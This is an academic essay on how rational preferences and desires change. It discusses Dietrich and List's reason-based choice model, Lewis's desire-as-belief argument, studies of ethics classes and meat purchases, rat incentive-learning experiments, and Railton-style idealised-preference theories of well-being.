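Besides ordinary learning, the framework can represent a change that starts with desirabilities. Richard Bradley has developed a rule for this called generalised conditioning. Suppose Clara thinks there is a 0.5 chance that the job would involve ruining people. At first she values the job at 10 either way. Then she comes to regard ruining people as 8 points worse than before. The job is now worth 2 if it involves ruining people and still 10 if it doesn't, so overall it is worth (0.5 × 2) + (0.5 × 10) = 6. If another job is worth 7 to her, she will now prefer that one, even though her probabilities have not changed.

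The rule takes the 8-point drop as given, whether it came from reading a bankrupt customer's letters or from taking a pill. Strohmaier and Messerli call this an input-assimilation model because it shows how a person's other preferences should adjust once some have changed.

### Changing what motivates a person

Dietrich and List (2013), in *A reason-based theory of rational choice*, try to explain how changes like Clara's arise. In their model, a person's preferences depend on which properties currently motivate the person and on a fixed ranking of bundles of properties, called the weighing relation. To compare two options, we list only the motivating properties each one has and see which bundle ranks higher.

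Suppose job X has high pay and does harm, and job Y has neither property. Clara's ranking of the bundles, from best to worst, is pay alone, neither property, pay with harm, and harm alone. Her preference then depends on what motivates her:

| What motivates Clara | Bundle for X | Bundle for Y | Her preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay only | Pay | Neither | X |
| Pay and harm | Pay with harm | Neither | Y |
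| Harm only | Harm | Neither | Y |
| Neither | Neither | Neither | Indifferent |

Clara is choosing between X, which pays but does harm, and Y, which does neither. If only pay motivates her, she prefers X. When harm comes to motivate her too, she switches to Y. She may have known all along that X does harm, so her preference can change even between fully described outcomes. Standard decision theory keeps preferences between such outcomes fixed.

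Dietrich and List derive the fixed ranking from two axioms. The first is that a person is indifferent between options that have the same motivating properties. The second is that when new properties start to motivate the person, their preference between two options stays the same if neither option has any of the new properties. Dietrich and List prove that a person's preferences satisfy both axioms, whatever motivates the person, if and only if a single ranking of bundles generates all of those preferences.

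Dietrich and List consider an apparent counterexample to the second axiom. A man prefers McDonald's to an organic vegan restaurant for teetotallers. Then he starts to care whether dinner includes Bordeaux, and he comes to prefer the vegan restaurant, although neither place serves wine. Dietrich and List reply that another property, such as having sophisticated food, must also have begun to motivate him. They are probably right about him, but we could protect the axiom from any example by assuming that another property had begun to matter, so we should look for other signs that he now cares about sophisticated food.

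The ranking does not have to come from adding up separate weights, so the model can represent undercutting better than the weighing model did. In the example of songs about a real crime, the concertgoer might rank a funny song above no song, but rank a song that mocks the victims equal to no song, whether or not it is funny. For her, cruelty removes the appeal of the joke without counting against the song in any other way.

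No set of weights could produce this ranking. If a cruel song that isn't funny is level with no song, cruelty has a weight of 0. If a song that is both funny and cruel is also level with no song, funniness must have a weight of 0 too. But she ranks a funny song that isn't cruel above no song, so the weight of funniness must be positive. The weighing model could explain the lost appeal only by setting the strength of her desire to 0, but here it follows from how she ranks the two properties together.

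### Is the fixed ranking another desire?

Even before harm motivated Clara, she ranked options with both pay and harm below options with neither. This ranking looks like weighing at a deeper level. A Humean could say that she had a standing desire not to do harm, and that something activated it. Strohmaier and Messerli also regard the ranking as a kind of preference, and conclude that the model does not account for truly fundamental preference change.

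Dietrich and List leave open whether the ranking is a set of judgements about which bundles are better, or a set of dispositions to prefer some bundles to others once their properties motivate the person. On the first reading, Clara already judged that high pay was not worth the harm, but this judgement did not influence her until harm began to motivate her. A rationalist might think this accurately describes many people in well-paid jobs.

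The ranking is harder to read as a set of judgements if it is circular, which the axioms allow. In one of Dietrich and List's examples, cars can be fast, big or environmentally friendly, and every car on the market has exactly two of these properties. Someone can have consistent preferences among these cars, whatever motivates them, even if their underlying ranking puts fast above big, big above environmentally friendly, and environmentally friendly above fast. It would be strange to call these judgements about what is better. Dietrich and List show that the ranking cannot be circular if, for every possible bundle of properties, some option has exactly those properties.

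Keeping the ranking fixed also rules out some changes that seem possible. Strohmaier and Messerli describe a student called Paris who ranks every bundle that includes a lot of mathematics below the empty bundle. Physics involves a lot of mathematics. Medicine does not, and it has a great professor. Whatever motivates Paris, she can never strictly prefer physics to medicine. She could come to love mathematics only if her ranking changed, and the model does not explain how it could. Dietrich and List say it is an open question whether deliberation can change the ranking.

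Dietrich and List suggest three possible explanations of why a property begins to motivate someone. The first is that the person has to be able to distinguish options that have the property from options that don't. The second is that the person has to understand it vividly. A policy maker who supports an invasion for the sake of cheap oil may know that it means war without grasping what a war is like, and hearing from someone who lived through one might change that. The third is that the person has to pay attention to the property when comparing options. Dietrich and List think only a version of this third explanation makes it possible to ask which properties ought to matter, because it allows that people partly control which ones they consider.

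The axioms are compatible with all of these explanations, and also with a pill having caused the change. Dietrich and List call a change "reason-based" when someone rationally revises their preferences in response to a change in what motivates them. One of their examples is a businessman who survives a plane crash and decides to devote his life to charity instead of making money. The crash taught him nothing about charity, though it may have made him ask what his money was for. To tell whether he revised his preference rationally, we would need to know more about his thinking than the model includes.

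Dietrich and List also offer a normative version of the model, which replaces the properties that do motivate a person with those that ought to and requires the ranking to meet whatever standards apply to it. Suppose harm ought to matter to Clara and her ranking meets those standards. Then her preference for Y is justified, while her earlier preference for X was not. But this assesses only the preference she has at a given time, not how she came to have it. If a pill had made harm matter to her, she would have ended up with the same motivating properties and ranking, and her preference for Y would still be justified.

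Strohmaier and Messerli's own model is meant to explain why an experience changes one person's preferences and not another's. Two medical students, Doyle and Paris, prefer medicine to physics equally strongly. A patient dies in front of them. Neither learns anything relevant, since both already knew that patients die and had a good sense of how it would feel. Doyle switches to physics, while Paris stays in medicine. On their account, Paris was more committed to her preference, so it would take a more intense experience to change it.

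They rightly distinguish this commitment from the strength of a preference. Most people only slightly prefer having $1,010 in the bank to having $1,000, but it would take something like a religious conversion to reverse that preference. But the intensity of an experience does not measure how good a reason it provides. A dull statistic about doctors' lives might give Doyle a better reason to leave medicine than the worst day of his training.

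### Lewis's argument about desire and belief

The philosopher David Lewis argued in 1988, and again in 1996, that no rational person could keep how much they want something equal to their degree of belief that it is good. A rationalist might hope for this equality because probability theory already gives us good rules for changing beliefs in response to evidence, and those rules would then apply to desires too.

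Suppose a town may get a bypass. Let *A* be the proposition that the bypass goes ahead, and measure desirability from 0 to 1. Lewis's target was the equation

*V*(*A*) = *P*(*A* is good).

He also assumed Invariance, which is the principle that learning *A* does not change how desirable *A* is. If a resident learns that the bypass is going ahead, the equation should still hold, so the new desirability of *A* should equal the probability that *A* is good given *A*. By Invariance, this is the same as the old desirability. It follows that

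*P*(*A* is good) = *P*(*A* is good | *A*).

Whether the bypass goes ahead must be probabilistically independent of whether it would be good. The equation applies to a rational person at all times, so the two must stay independent whatever else the resident learns.

Suppose the resident gives *A* a probability of 0.5 and "*A* is good" a probability of 0.4, and that the two are initially independent. Then the probability that both are true is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. The probability is 0.3 that only *A* is true, 0.2 that only "*A* is good" is true, and 0.3 that neither is.

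A reliable friend then says that the bypass is good, or that it will go ahead, or both. The resident rules out the possibility that neither is true and divides the remaining probabilities by their total of 0.7. The probability that the bypass is good rises to 0.4 ÷ 0.7, or about 0.57. But the friend's remark rules out none of the cases in which the bypass goes ahead, so the probability that it is good, given that it goes ahead, is still 0.2 ÷ 0.5, or 0.4. The two claims are no longer independent, so the equation and Invariance cannot both hold.

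In *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* (2015), Bradley and Orri Stefánsson reply that Invariance is false in Jeffrey's theory, which Lewis used for his argument. On the usual interpretation, Jeffrey's desirability measures how welcome the news of a proposition would be. A logical truth is never news, so its desirability is always zero. The desirabilities of *A* and not-*A*, weighted by their probabilities, must therefore average zero.

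For example, if *A* has probability 0.5 and desirability 10, then not-*A* has desirability −10. Suppose the probability of *A* rises to 0.9 but the resident still thinks the bypass is 20 points better than no bypass. The desirability of *A* falls to 2 and that of not-*A* to −18, because (0.9 × 2) + (0.1 × −18) = 0. When the resident becomes certain of *A*, its desirability reaches 0. Similarly, someone who is almost sure of surviving the day would not be excited to hear that they will, but would be devastated to hear that they won't.

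A rationalist may object that how good the bypass is should not depend on how probable it is. Bradley and Stefánsson answer that learning *A* need not change which possibilities are better than others. It changes only the numbers assigned to them, because Jeffrey measures desirability from a fixed neutral point.

This answer works for news value, but a standing desire does not seem to disappear when we are certain it is fulfilled. A mother who knows that her son is safe still wants him to be safe. Lewis's simple argument assumes only the equation, Invariance and the usual rule for updating probabilities. If Invariance holds for the strength of standing desires, his argument still applies to a rationalist who equates that strength with a probability of goodness.

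The bypass example suggests another way to avoid the conflict. After the friend's remark, how much the resident should want the bypass seems to depend more on how good it would be if it went ahead than on the overall probability that it is good. That probability may have risen partly because of cases in which the bypass never goes ahead. If we instead use the probability that the bypass is good given *A*, we get 0.4 both before and after the resident learns that it is going ahead, so there is no conflict.

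John Broome's alternative to Lewis's equation uses probabilities of this kind. It also allows for more than two levels of goodness, and an example from Bradley and Stefánsson shows why we need them. Two friends, Ann and Bob, are about to drown. We may be 0.9 sure that saving Ann would be good, and think that saving both would be about twice as desirable. On Lewis's equation, the probability that saving both is good would then have to be about 1.8, which is impossible. We can be just as sure that a small benefit is good as that a large one is, so our confidence that something is good cannot measure how much we should want it.

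Broome instead equates the desirability of *A* with the expected goodness of the world given *A*. We multiply each level of goodness by its probability given *A* and add the results. Suppose we are sure that saving one friend would bring the world to level 10 and saving both would bring it to level 20. Then saving both is twice as desirable, and no probability has to exceed 1. A theory like Gregory's, on which desires are beliefs about reasons, could similarly let the strength of a desire depend on how strong we think the reason is.

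Bradley and Stefánsson show that Broome's equation follows from Jeffrey's formula if we group possible worlds by how good they are. But Jeffrey's desirabilities change when a person learns *A*, so the worlds at a given level of goodness must change too. Which worlds belong to a level therefore depends partly on the person's attitudes.

Lewis thought his opponents had to accept Invariance because a completely specific possibility would include a hypothesis about what is good. We could then evaluate the possibility by that hypothesis, without consulting our own opinions. He said we should place a high value on the possibility that pain is the only good and we are all about to suffer forever, however improbable we think it. Bradley and Stefánsson reply that this requires propositions that describe their own goodness. Someone can believe that it would be good if it rained tomorrow without accepting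 such propositions, and a formal model can leave them out.

So Lewis has not shown that rational desires cannot follow beliefs about the good, but Broome's equation does not show that they do. Bradley and Stefánsson point out that Humeans can accept the equation too, if they hold that people's desires ultimately determine how good a world is. If Clara comes to think that the lender makes the world worse and wants the job less, the equation holds whether her belief changed her desire or her desire changed her belief.

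### Reasoning from one preference to another

The equations describe how a person's attitudes should fit together, but a person might achieve that fit by luck. In *Reasoning with preferences?* (2006), Broome begins with rational requirements of this kind, such as not having contradictory beliefs and believing what obviously follows from what we already believe. We often meet the second requirement by reasoning, and Broome asks whether we can also meet requirements on our preferences by reasoning.

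Suppose Clara prefers job X to job Y and job Y to job Z, but has never compared X with Z. Rationality seems to require her to prefer X to Z. She could work out that her preferences commit her to this, but that would only give her a belief about her preferences. To reason *with* her preferences, she would have to form the preference for X over Z from the two she already has.

It seems possible to reason from existing preferences to a new one, and this is different from finding a means to an end. Preferring X to Z does not help Clara get anything else she wants. Sinhababu's rule that reasoning can only combine desires with beliefs about means, or break up such combinations, would therefore be too narrow. But Clara's reasoning still starts from preferences, so a less strict Humean can accept it.

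Dietrich, Staras and Sugden (2019), in *A Broomean Model of Rationality and Reasoning*, turn Broome's account of reasoning into a formal model and ask how far such reasoning can make us more rational. They argue that it can help us meet requirements to have the attitudes that follow from those we already have, but does not in general make us consistent.

Clara might also prefer Z to X. Reasoning from her first two preferences would then give her the opposite preference as well, for X over Z. To become consistent, she would have to give up a preference, but this reasoning only adds them.

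Other formal work deals with which old preferences to give up when a new one conflicts with them. Haret and Wallner (2021), in *An AGM Approach to Revising Preferences*, adapt the AGM theory of belief revision, named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson. Under Haret and Wallner's rule, a person must accept the new preference and keep as much of the old ranking as possible. When some of the old comparisons have to go, a second ranking determines which ones to keep.

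Suppose Clara prefers X to Y and Y to Z, and then comes to prefer Z to X. She can't keep both old comparisons, because her preferences would then form a cycle. If she ranks the comparison of X with Y higher, she keeps that one, and her new order is Z, X, Y. If she ranks the comparison of Y with Z higher, her new order is Y, Z, X. If she ranks them equally, she gives up both and is left only with her preference for Z over X.

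Haret and Wallner deliberately set aside where the new preference comes from. It might be a moral commitment that conflicts with someone's inclinations, or a user's instruction to reorder search results. They aim to ensure that the person's choices about what to keep are coherent, not to determine which choices are right.

But which of her old preferences Clara should keep can depend on why she formed the new one. Suppose she now prefers Z to X because she learned that X does harm. If Y is harmless, the same fact counts against preferring X to Y, so she should rank the jobs Y, Z, X. If Y does just as much harm as X, she has no new reason to prefer Y to X, and Z, X, Y makes more sense. Haret and Wallner's rule can produce either order, but only if we supply a suitable ranking of the comparisons. Dietrich and List's model explains the difference more directly, because once harm motivates Clara,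 it affects how she compares every job that does harm.

If a hypnotist had told Clara to prefer Z to X, we would have no reason to expect her to change her mind about other harmful jobs. So if her new preference extends to other jobs that share the feature she objects to, that is some evidence that she revised it rationally. It isn't proof, because a drug that made her averse to harm in general could reorder the three jobs in the same way.

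## Experiments on how facts and experience change wants

Because Clara is invented, we can stipulate whether a reason or a drug reordered her preferences. Experimenters have to infer what changed a preference from what people and animals do, and they are usually studying another question, such as whether ethics classes do any good or how the brain produces cravings. Their results still show which changes of desire happen, and sometimes what causes them.

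### Students who studied the ethics of meat

Before running the experiment in *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?* (2020), Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer disagreed about what the result would be. Cokelet and Singer expected students who discussed the ethics of eating meat to buy less of it. Schwitzgebel expected no detectable change. In earlier research, he had found that philosophy professors were much more likely than other professors to call eating meat morally bad, but reported eating it about as often.

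One study included 1,143 students in four introductory philosophy classes at the University of California, Riverside. About half read an article by the philosopher James Rachels, who argues that our enjoyment of meat does not justify the suffering of factory-farmed animals. They discussed it in small groups for fifty minutes and could also watch a video with footage of factory farms. The other students read and discussed an article by Peter Singer about giving to charity. The researchers then obtained campus dining-card records for 495 students, covering 13,642 purchases before and after the discussions.

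The researchers focused on purchases of at least $4.99 to leave out most snacks. In the group that discussed meat, the share of these purchases that contained meat fell from 52 to 45 per cent, while in the charity group it stayed at 52 per cent. The researchers found no sign that the effect faded over the following weeks. In an anonymous questionnaire, 43 per cent of the meat group agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29 per cent of the charity group.

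The researchers also sent students $10 vouchers for a campus restaurant, but in both groups only 10 per cent of those who used them bought something vegetarian. However, only a third of the students used the vouchers. Students were not assigned to the groups entirely at random, and the teaching assistants who led the meat discussions were all vegetarians who had volunteered for the topic.

Even if the class caused the change, it may not have done so through argument. Scientific American reported that Schwitzgebel suspected social influence had mattered most and rational argument least, while his co-authors thought reason might have played a bigger role. In Daily Nous' *Moral Philosophy Courses Can Change Students' Behavior*, Cokelet calls the result evidence that "reason can be in the driver's seat for some people".

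Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer tried to find out in a 2023 follow-up, *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*. This time 730 students read and discussed Rachels, but only about half of the discussion groups watched the film, and most of the teaching assistants were not vegetarians. The researchers had purchase records for just 113 of these students and compared them with 226 students who were not taking any of the classes. The table gives the share of purchases of at least $4.99 that contained meat, for both studies.

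| Group | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| First study, charity discussion | 52% | 52% |
| First study, meat discussion | 52% | 45% |
| Follow-up, no class | 52% | 53% |
| Follow-up, meat discussion without film | 50% | 47% |
| Follow-up, meat discussion with film | 51% | 37% |

The small drop without the film could easily be chance. When the researchers counted purchases of every size, the drop in that group, from 30 to 25 per cent, was barely statistically significant. Students' opinions changed about as much without the film as with it. Meat purchases fell by a similar amount whether or not the teaching assistant was a vegetarian.

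The effect probably does not depend on gruesome footage or a vegetarian teacher, but classmates may have influenced one another. At the end of each discussion, students could anonymously pledge to avoid factory-farmed meat for 24 hours. The share who pledged ranged from 5 per cent to 79 per cent across groups. One assistant said that a student had stood up and announced their own pledge, which seemed to encourage the others.

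### What the students' receipts can show

A Humean can explain the fall in purchases in the same way as Roberta's decision to hand out leaflets. Most students presumably disliked animal suffering already, and the class made them think about it. This explanation fits Rachels's argument. He claims only that people's enjoyment of meat doesn't justify the suffering, so a student could accept the whole argument and still crave meat.

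The weighing model would also explain why many students seem to have cut down slightly on meat, while the researchers could identify only one who had apparently turned vegetarian in the first study. Suppose a student usually wants a chicken sandwich with strength 5 and a cheese quesadilla with strength 4. If the class adds an aversion of strength 2 to the chicken, they will usually buy the quesadilla. But on a day when they want the chicken with strength 8, they will still buy it.

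A rationalist can reply that some students stopped wanting meat because they saw what was wrong with it. We can't determine this from the receipts alone, because a student who no longer wants bacon may buy the same lunch as one who wants it but resists. We would also need to know whether the students still felt a desire for meat when it was available.

If the students were responding to reasons, though, we would expect their opinions to predict their purchases better than they did. In the first study, the correlation between agreeing that factory-farmed meat is unethical and buying meat was only −0.13, where 0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one. In the follow-up, meat was in 20 per cent of purchases by students who thought eating factory-farmed meat was unethical and 26 per cent of purchases by those who did not.

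This is also awkward for Humeans who think the class worked by combining a new moral belief with an old desire to do what is right. Schwitzgebel and colleagues suggest that some students may have come to find ham less appealing without changing their beliefs or planning to avoid it. That could be a merely causal change, like losing one's appetite for tripe.

More surprisingly, students in the charity discussion, who had read Singer's case against spending money on luxuries, were less inclined than the meat group to say they planned to avoid such spending. Perhaps they resented the challenge, or perhaps the article made them imagine more vividly what they would have to give up. If the second explanation is right, the effect might count in favour of their desire for luxuries under Brandt's procedure.

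### Larger reviews of the evidence

Other attempts to persuade people to eat less meat have mostly had very small effects. *Meaningfully reducing meat consumption is an unsolved problem* (Seth Ariel Green and colleagues, 2025) combined 41 randomised trials that measured what people ate at least a day after the attempt began. On average, the attempts reduced consumption of meat and animal products by 0.07 standard deviations. According to Faunalytics' *Convincing People To Stop Eating Meat Isn't Easy*, this means researchers would have to try to persuade about fifty people for one to cut down.

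Jan (2025), in *Evaluation 2 of "Meaningfully reducing consumption of meat and animal products"*, criticises the review for leaving out small studies and guessing at many of the effect sizes. But a larger review with different methods, *A Meta-Analysis Assessing the Effectiveness of Demand-Side Interventions for Sustainable Food Consumption* (2026), also found small effects on average across 110 articles on food choice and food waste. Much of the overall effect came from changing the setting in which people choose, such as making the plant-based meal the default. Busch (2026), in *Small on average*, quotes one of the researchers, Paul Lohmann: "Providing information alone does not do much to change behaviour."

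These averages are weaker evidence against the rationalist than they seem. The rationalist claims only that facts can rationally change what people want, which could be true even if a leaflet usually doesn't do so. A small average change could include a few people whose wants changed completely.

The success of defaults makes it harder to study desires through purchases. Someone who accepts lentils because they are the default meal with their ticket may want beef as much as before. People could presumably also want meat less but keep buying it out of habit.

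### Rats that had to taste the drink first

Experimenters can control nearly everything a rat has ever tasted, and Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine used this to study how animals learn what is worth working for. *Incentive learning vs dead sea salt experiment*, an essay on the neuroscience of motivation, describes one of their experiments. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for sugar water and to pull a chain for food pellets. The experimenters then tested the rats when they were thirsty instead of hungry, with the lever and chain disconnected so that the rats could learn nothing new from using them.

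Thirsty rats pressed the lever associated with the drink no more often than they pulled the chain. Other rats had previously received sugar water and pellets while thirsty, in sessions with no lever or chain. When tested, these rats pressed the lever much more than they pulled the chain.

The lever wasn't there in the earlier sessions, so the rats must have learned something about the sugar water. A Humean can say they learned that it relieves thirst, and that this belief combined with their desire for relief to give them a derived desire for the drink. Alternatively, drinking it while thirsty may have made the sugar water itself more attractive to them in that state, as Railton's account of learning within desire would suggest. Both explanations predict more lever pressing, so the experiment doesn't favour either. It also doesn't give the rationalist an example of rational revision, since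 we have no evidence that the rats took anything to be a reason.

In a 1992 study, Balleine found that rats that had learned to press a lever for food while hungry kept pressing it frequently when they were full, but rarely opened the flap to get the food. Rats that had trained when full and were now hungry pressed slowly but opened the flap often. So opening the flap depended on how hungry the rats were now, while pressing the lever depended on how hungry they had been during training. Their pressing changed to match their current hunger only after they had eaten the food in their new state.

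The full rats kept pressing the lever for food that they then ignored, like a lawyer who still works weekends for a job she has decided is not worth having. We could call this a failure of rationality, or doubt that pressing the lever expressed a desire for food. Humeans and rationalists can accept either description, because both think that a rational creature that wanted only food from the lever would lose interest in it once full.

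Dickinson had a similar experience on holiday in Sicily. He ate some watermelon, then drank too much wine that evening and was sick. The next morning he was thirsty and went looking for more watermelon. He felt no nausea until he was close enough to see the melons on the stalls, and he gagged when he put some in his mouth. He had developed an aversion to eating watermelon, but it had not yet changed his plan to find one.

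### An instant craving for salt

In the next experiment, the rats did not need to taste anything in their new state. Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, put rats in a chamber where a metal lever sometimes came out of the wall as a sound played. Each time, a tube then squirted a solution about three times as salty as seawater into the rat's mouth. The rats soon learned to turn away from the lever, and some pressed themselves against the opposite wall. A second lever was followed by sugar water, and a third by nothing.

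After at least fifty of these unpleasant experiences, the researchers injected the rats with drugs that mimic the body's signals of salt deficiency. The rats had never been short of salt before. The next day, when the lever appeared without any salt solution, the rats immediately went up to it, sniffed it and gnawed it. They still ignored the lever that signalled nothing, so the injections had not just made them more excitable. When the researchers gave them the salt solution again later that day, the rats mostly reacted as they normally did to pleasant tastes.

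The rats were much less drawn to the lever once their sodium had returned to normal a few days later. They had not tasted the solution since the day of the test, so unpleasant new experiences could not explain the change. Robinson and Berridge conclude that cravings are more than stored memories of pleasure. An animal's current bodily state can change how it responds to something it learned about earlier.

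The lever signalled salt throughout, but it repelled the rats before the injections and attracted them afterwards. This fits the Humean claim that information moves us only in combination with something else, such as a need or a desire. Until the injections, the rats had shown only disgust at the salt solution, so it seems more natural to say that the injections gave them a new desire than that they activated a standing desire for salt, as a Humean might add.

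The rats did not come to want salt by recognising that they needed it, though a rationalist could point out that they did need it, which makes the new desire appropriate. Gnawing on metal was also not a sensible way to get salt, because the solution had always arrived whatever the rats did. The change seems merely causal, though it would usually be useful to a rat in the wild. Rationalists who already exempt hunger from their theory can exempt a craving for salt in the same way.

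These rats adjusted at once, but Dickinson and Balleine's thirsty rats had to taste the sugar water first. *Incentive learning vs dead sea salt experiment* suggests that the delay before the reward may explain the difference. The salt had always arrived just as the lever went back into the wall, while a rat that pressed for a drink still had to walk over and get it. Balleine's rats showed the same pattern. Hunger immediately affected how they used the flap right in front of the food, but it didn't affect their use of the more distant lever until they had eaten.

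### Taking the fact back

None of these experimenters later told their subjects that what they had learned was false. Doing so could help show why a desire changed. A desire based on a reason should go away when the person learns that the reason was false, as Anna's grudge did, but a conditioned desire or aversion may persist. Dickinson, for example, might still have gagged on the melon even if he had been certain that the wine had made him sick.

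Psychologists have often found that attitudes persist after such corrections. In 1975 Lee Ross, Mark Lepper and Michael Hubbard asked students to tell real suicide notes from fake ones and gave them invented scores. They then explained that the scores had nothing to do with the students' performance. Students given high scores still rated their ability more highly than students given low scores did.

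In *Belief Echoes* (2016), Emily Thorson found a similar effect on people's feelings about politicians. Her participants read a damaging claim about a candidate and then a correction. Even when they accepted the correction, they thought less of the candidate than people who had never seen the claim.

Their dislike was not necessarily conditioned. The students in the earlier experiment also held on to a belief about their own ability, and beliefs can rest on reasons. The students may have thought of other evidence in the meantime, such as a talent for reading people, that the correction did not undermine. Thorson's participants might similarly have decided that the candidate seemed shifty. A rationalist can also say that some of the participants responded to a reason at first and then failed to respond properly when they lost it.

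An attitude that was never based on a reason can also disappear. The rats lost much of their interest in the lever when their sodium returned to normal, though nobody had corrected any of their beliefs. A drug's effect on someone's desires may wear off in the same way.

In a more informative experiment, researchers would invent a brand of chocolate and tell one group of people that its makers use child labour. They would show a second group the wrapper next to disgusting pictures until both groups wanted the chocolate equally little. They would then tell the first group that the report was false, and remind the second that the pictures had nothing to do with the chocolate. If only the first group wanted it again, this would be good evidence that the report had not worked merely by making the brand unpleasant to think about.

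Humeans would predict this result too, because people who don't want to support child labour would no longer have that objection to the brand. As with Anna and the trombonist, the researchers could check for a more general aversion by saying that a different company was guilty. To find a rational change in an intrinsic desire, they would also have to test that general aversion by telling people something that bears on whether child labour is worth opposing for its own sake and later retracting it.

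## Idealised preferences as a standard of value

In the chocolate experiment, we would look for evidence that people had stopped wanting something for a reason. Many philosophers have tried to say what is good for people without relying on such evidence. They appeal to idealised preferences, those a person would have under improved conditions, such as full information and clear thinking. If we define a person's good by these preferences, it seems we need to know only what the person would want after learning the facts, not whether the facts were reasons for wanting it.

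Defining a person's good by their idealised preferences improves on the simpler view that whatever people want is good for them. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel 2009) describes a woman who desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart and doesn't know that they are incompatible. Marrying him would satisfy her desire but make her unhappy. People can also benefit from things they don't yet want, as when someone who has never tasted pineapple would love it. In the nineteenth century, Henry Sidgwick suggested that if we define the good by desire, we should use the desires a person would have given "a perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual" of what getting the thing would be like.

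Brandt's test, in which a desire must survive repeated exposure to the facts, belongs to this tradition. Later theories differ from his and from one another on whose preferences count and which conditions are ideal.

### Advice from a better-informed self

Railton proposed one of the most influential of these theories in "Moral Realism" (1986), long before his work on how desires learn. His example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and homesick in a foreign country and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie doesn't realise that he is dehydrated. Milk is hard to digest and would make him worse, but plenty of clear fluids would soon make him better.

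We then imagine Lonnie-Plus, who has complete and vivid knowledge of himself and his surroundings, has unlimited imagination, and makes no mistakes in choosing means to his ends. We ask what he would want himself to want if he were in Lonnie's position, not what he wants for himself as Lonnie-Plus. Presumably he would want to want clear fluids. On Railton's theory, clear fluids are therefore good for Lonnie and milk is not, whatever Lonnie craves.

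We ask what Lonnie-Plus would advise because he and Lonnie have different needs. Lonnie-Plus has no use for a guidebook, since he already knows everything in it, but he might well want Lonnie to buy one. *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* (Shemmer, 2011) gives the example of an uneducated labourer whose fully informed self has learned mathematics and loves proving difficult theorems. The informed self's wish to spend the evening on a theorem has little to do with what is good for the labourer. But the informed self knows what the labourer is like, and could want a different evening for him.

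In *Dispositional theories of value* (1999, first published in 1989), David Lewis defines value in general rather than one person's good. He holds that something is a value if and only if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions. For Lewis, to value something is to desire to desire it, and conditions are ideal when we imagine the thing as fully as possible. Someone judging value therefore needs an excellent imagination but does not need to know every fact. The theory reduces facts about value to facts about human psychology.

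Michael Smith's version also requires agreement. In a paper for the symposium at which Lewis presented his theory, Smith (1989) defended a similar account of what is right, and said it did not compete with Lewis's account of value. In *The Moral Problem*, Smith holds that we have reason to do what we would want ourselves to do if we were fully rational. A fully rational person has all the relevant true beliefs and no false ones, and has made their desires as coherent and unified as they can. Smith thinks that all fully rational people would come to have the same desires about what to do in any given circumstances. He accepts that if they would not, there are no reasons of the kind that people take themselves to be arguing about.

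These theories can have different implications for the callous digger. His informed self might want him to keep digging for relics, and on Railton's theory digging would then be good for him. Railton can still call it morally wrong, which he prefers to insisting that nobody could ever benefit from something repulsive. On Smith's theory, the digger has a reason to keep digging only if the kinder man, once fully rational, would also want someone in exactly the digger's circumstances to do so.

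### Why defer to the informed self?

Suppose Lonnie-Plus wants Lonnie to drink clear fluids. What he has learned may have given him a reason for this preference or only caused it, and either possibility is a problem for the theory.

If facts merely cause the informed self's preferences, it is hard to see why Lonnie should defer to them. Brandt's test faced the same difficulty. Learning the history of every cholera epidemic in perfect detail might leave Lonnie-Plus with a horror of drinking anything. He would know that the bottled water in Lonnie's hotel is safe and would cure Lonnie, but avoiding drink would matter more to him than feeling well. He would want Lonnie to want nothing to drink, yet we would not conclude that water was bad for Lonnie.

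If the facts instead reveal reasons, Lonnie-Plus prefers clear fluids because they will relieve the dehydration and stop Lonnie feeling miserable. But then those effects, rather than the preference, seem to make the fluids good for Lonnie. The preference is only a reliable sign that they are good for him, just as a good doctor's recommendation is a reliable sign that a treatment works. Socrates raises a similar problem in Plato's *Euthyphro* when he asks whether the gods love what is pious because it is pious, or whether it is pious because they love it.

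Railton seems at first to take the second option. He says that the facts about Lonnie's body and circumstances, not the wants of Lonnie-Plus, make it true that clear fluids are good for Lonnie. He compares Lonnie-Plus to an ideally informed physicist who judges that a sample of uranium has a one-in-five chance of decaying at a certain rate. The physicist gives that figure because it is the objective chance, which does not depend on the judgement.

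But Railton identifies the relevant facts about Lonnie by their influence on what the informed Lonnie-Plus would want, and does not say they are reasons independently of that influence. He allows that the influence might be "merely psychological" rather than something reason requires. So he cannot dismiss the horror of drinking as an unreasonable response to the history of cholera.

He does explain why people might care what their informed selves would want. When we wonder whether something we want is really good for us, we usually suspect that we know too little or are captivated by a few striking features. It would be reassuring to learn that we would still want ourselves to want it if we knew everything. Most ordinary doubts are like this, including any that Lonnie has about the milk. But hearing about Lonnie-Plus's horror of drinking would give Lonnie no reason to put down his glass.

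Railton also argues that a person's good, as he defines it, helps to explain what happens to them. Tad, another dehydrated traveller, wants clear fluids, drinks them and perks up. Lonnie drinks the milk and feels worse. Then he notices a sign for 7-Up, which reminds him of home, and he drinks several bottles and recovers. After a few more such trips, he may come to want clear drinks whenever he is ill abroad, without ever finding out why they help. Trial and error would then have brought his wants closer to what is good for him.

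This is a plausible account of how people learn what suits them, but Tad recovered because of the fluids, not because of Lonnie-Plus, who doesn't exist and so has no effect on anyone. Railton would agree, and even suggests that a good enough theory of how desires vary with beliefs would let us do without the imaginary adviser. We would still need to know why the facts that would sway such an adviser are the ones that matter.

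Clear fluids are good for Lonnie because they restore his health, but this explanation only moves the question to things that are good for their own sake. Zhuang (2025), in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, imagines a miserable traveller called David who wants to turn on the radio, though there is only boring news, and doesn't know that there is a music festival near his apartment. Suppose listening to music is intrinsically good for David. Zhuang asks how we could tell that his informed self would want him to go to the festival. If we can tell only because we already know that music is good for David, the analysis is circular. If we infer it from his present love of music, his good depends on his current state of mind, which Railton wanted to avoid. If we infer it from the music lover he would become with full information, it is unclear why this matters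 to David if he feels nothing for music now.

The charge of circularity is not convincing, because there can be a fact about what David's informed self would want even if we can't find it out. But the problem with the music lover he would become is serious. If David would come to love music only by being idealised, that love may be no more relevant to his evening than a love of theorems is to the labourer's.

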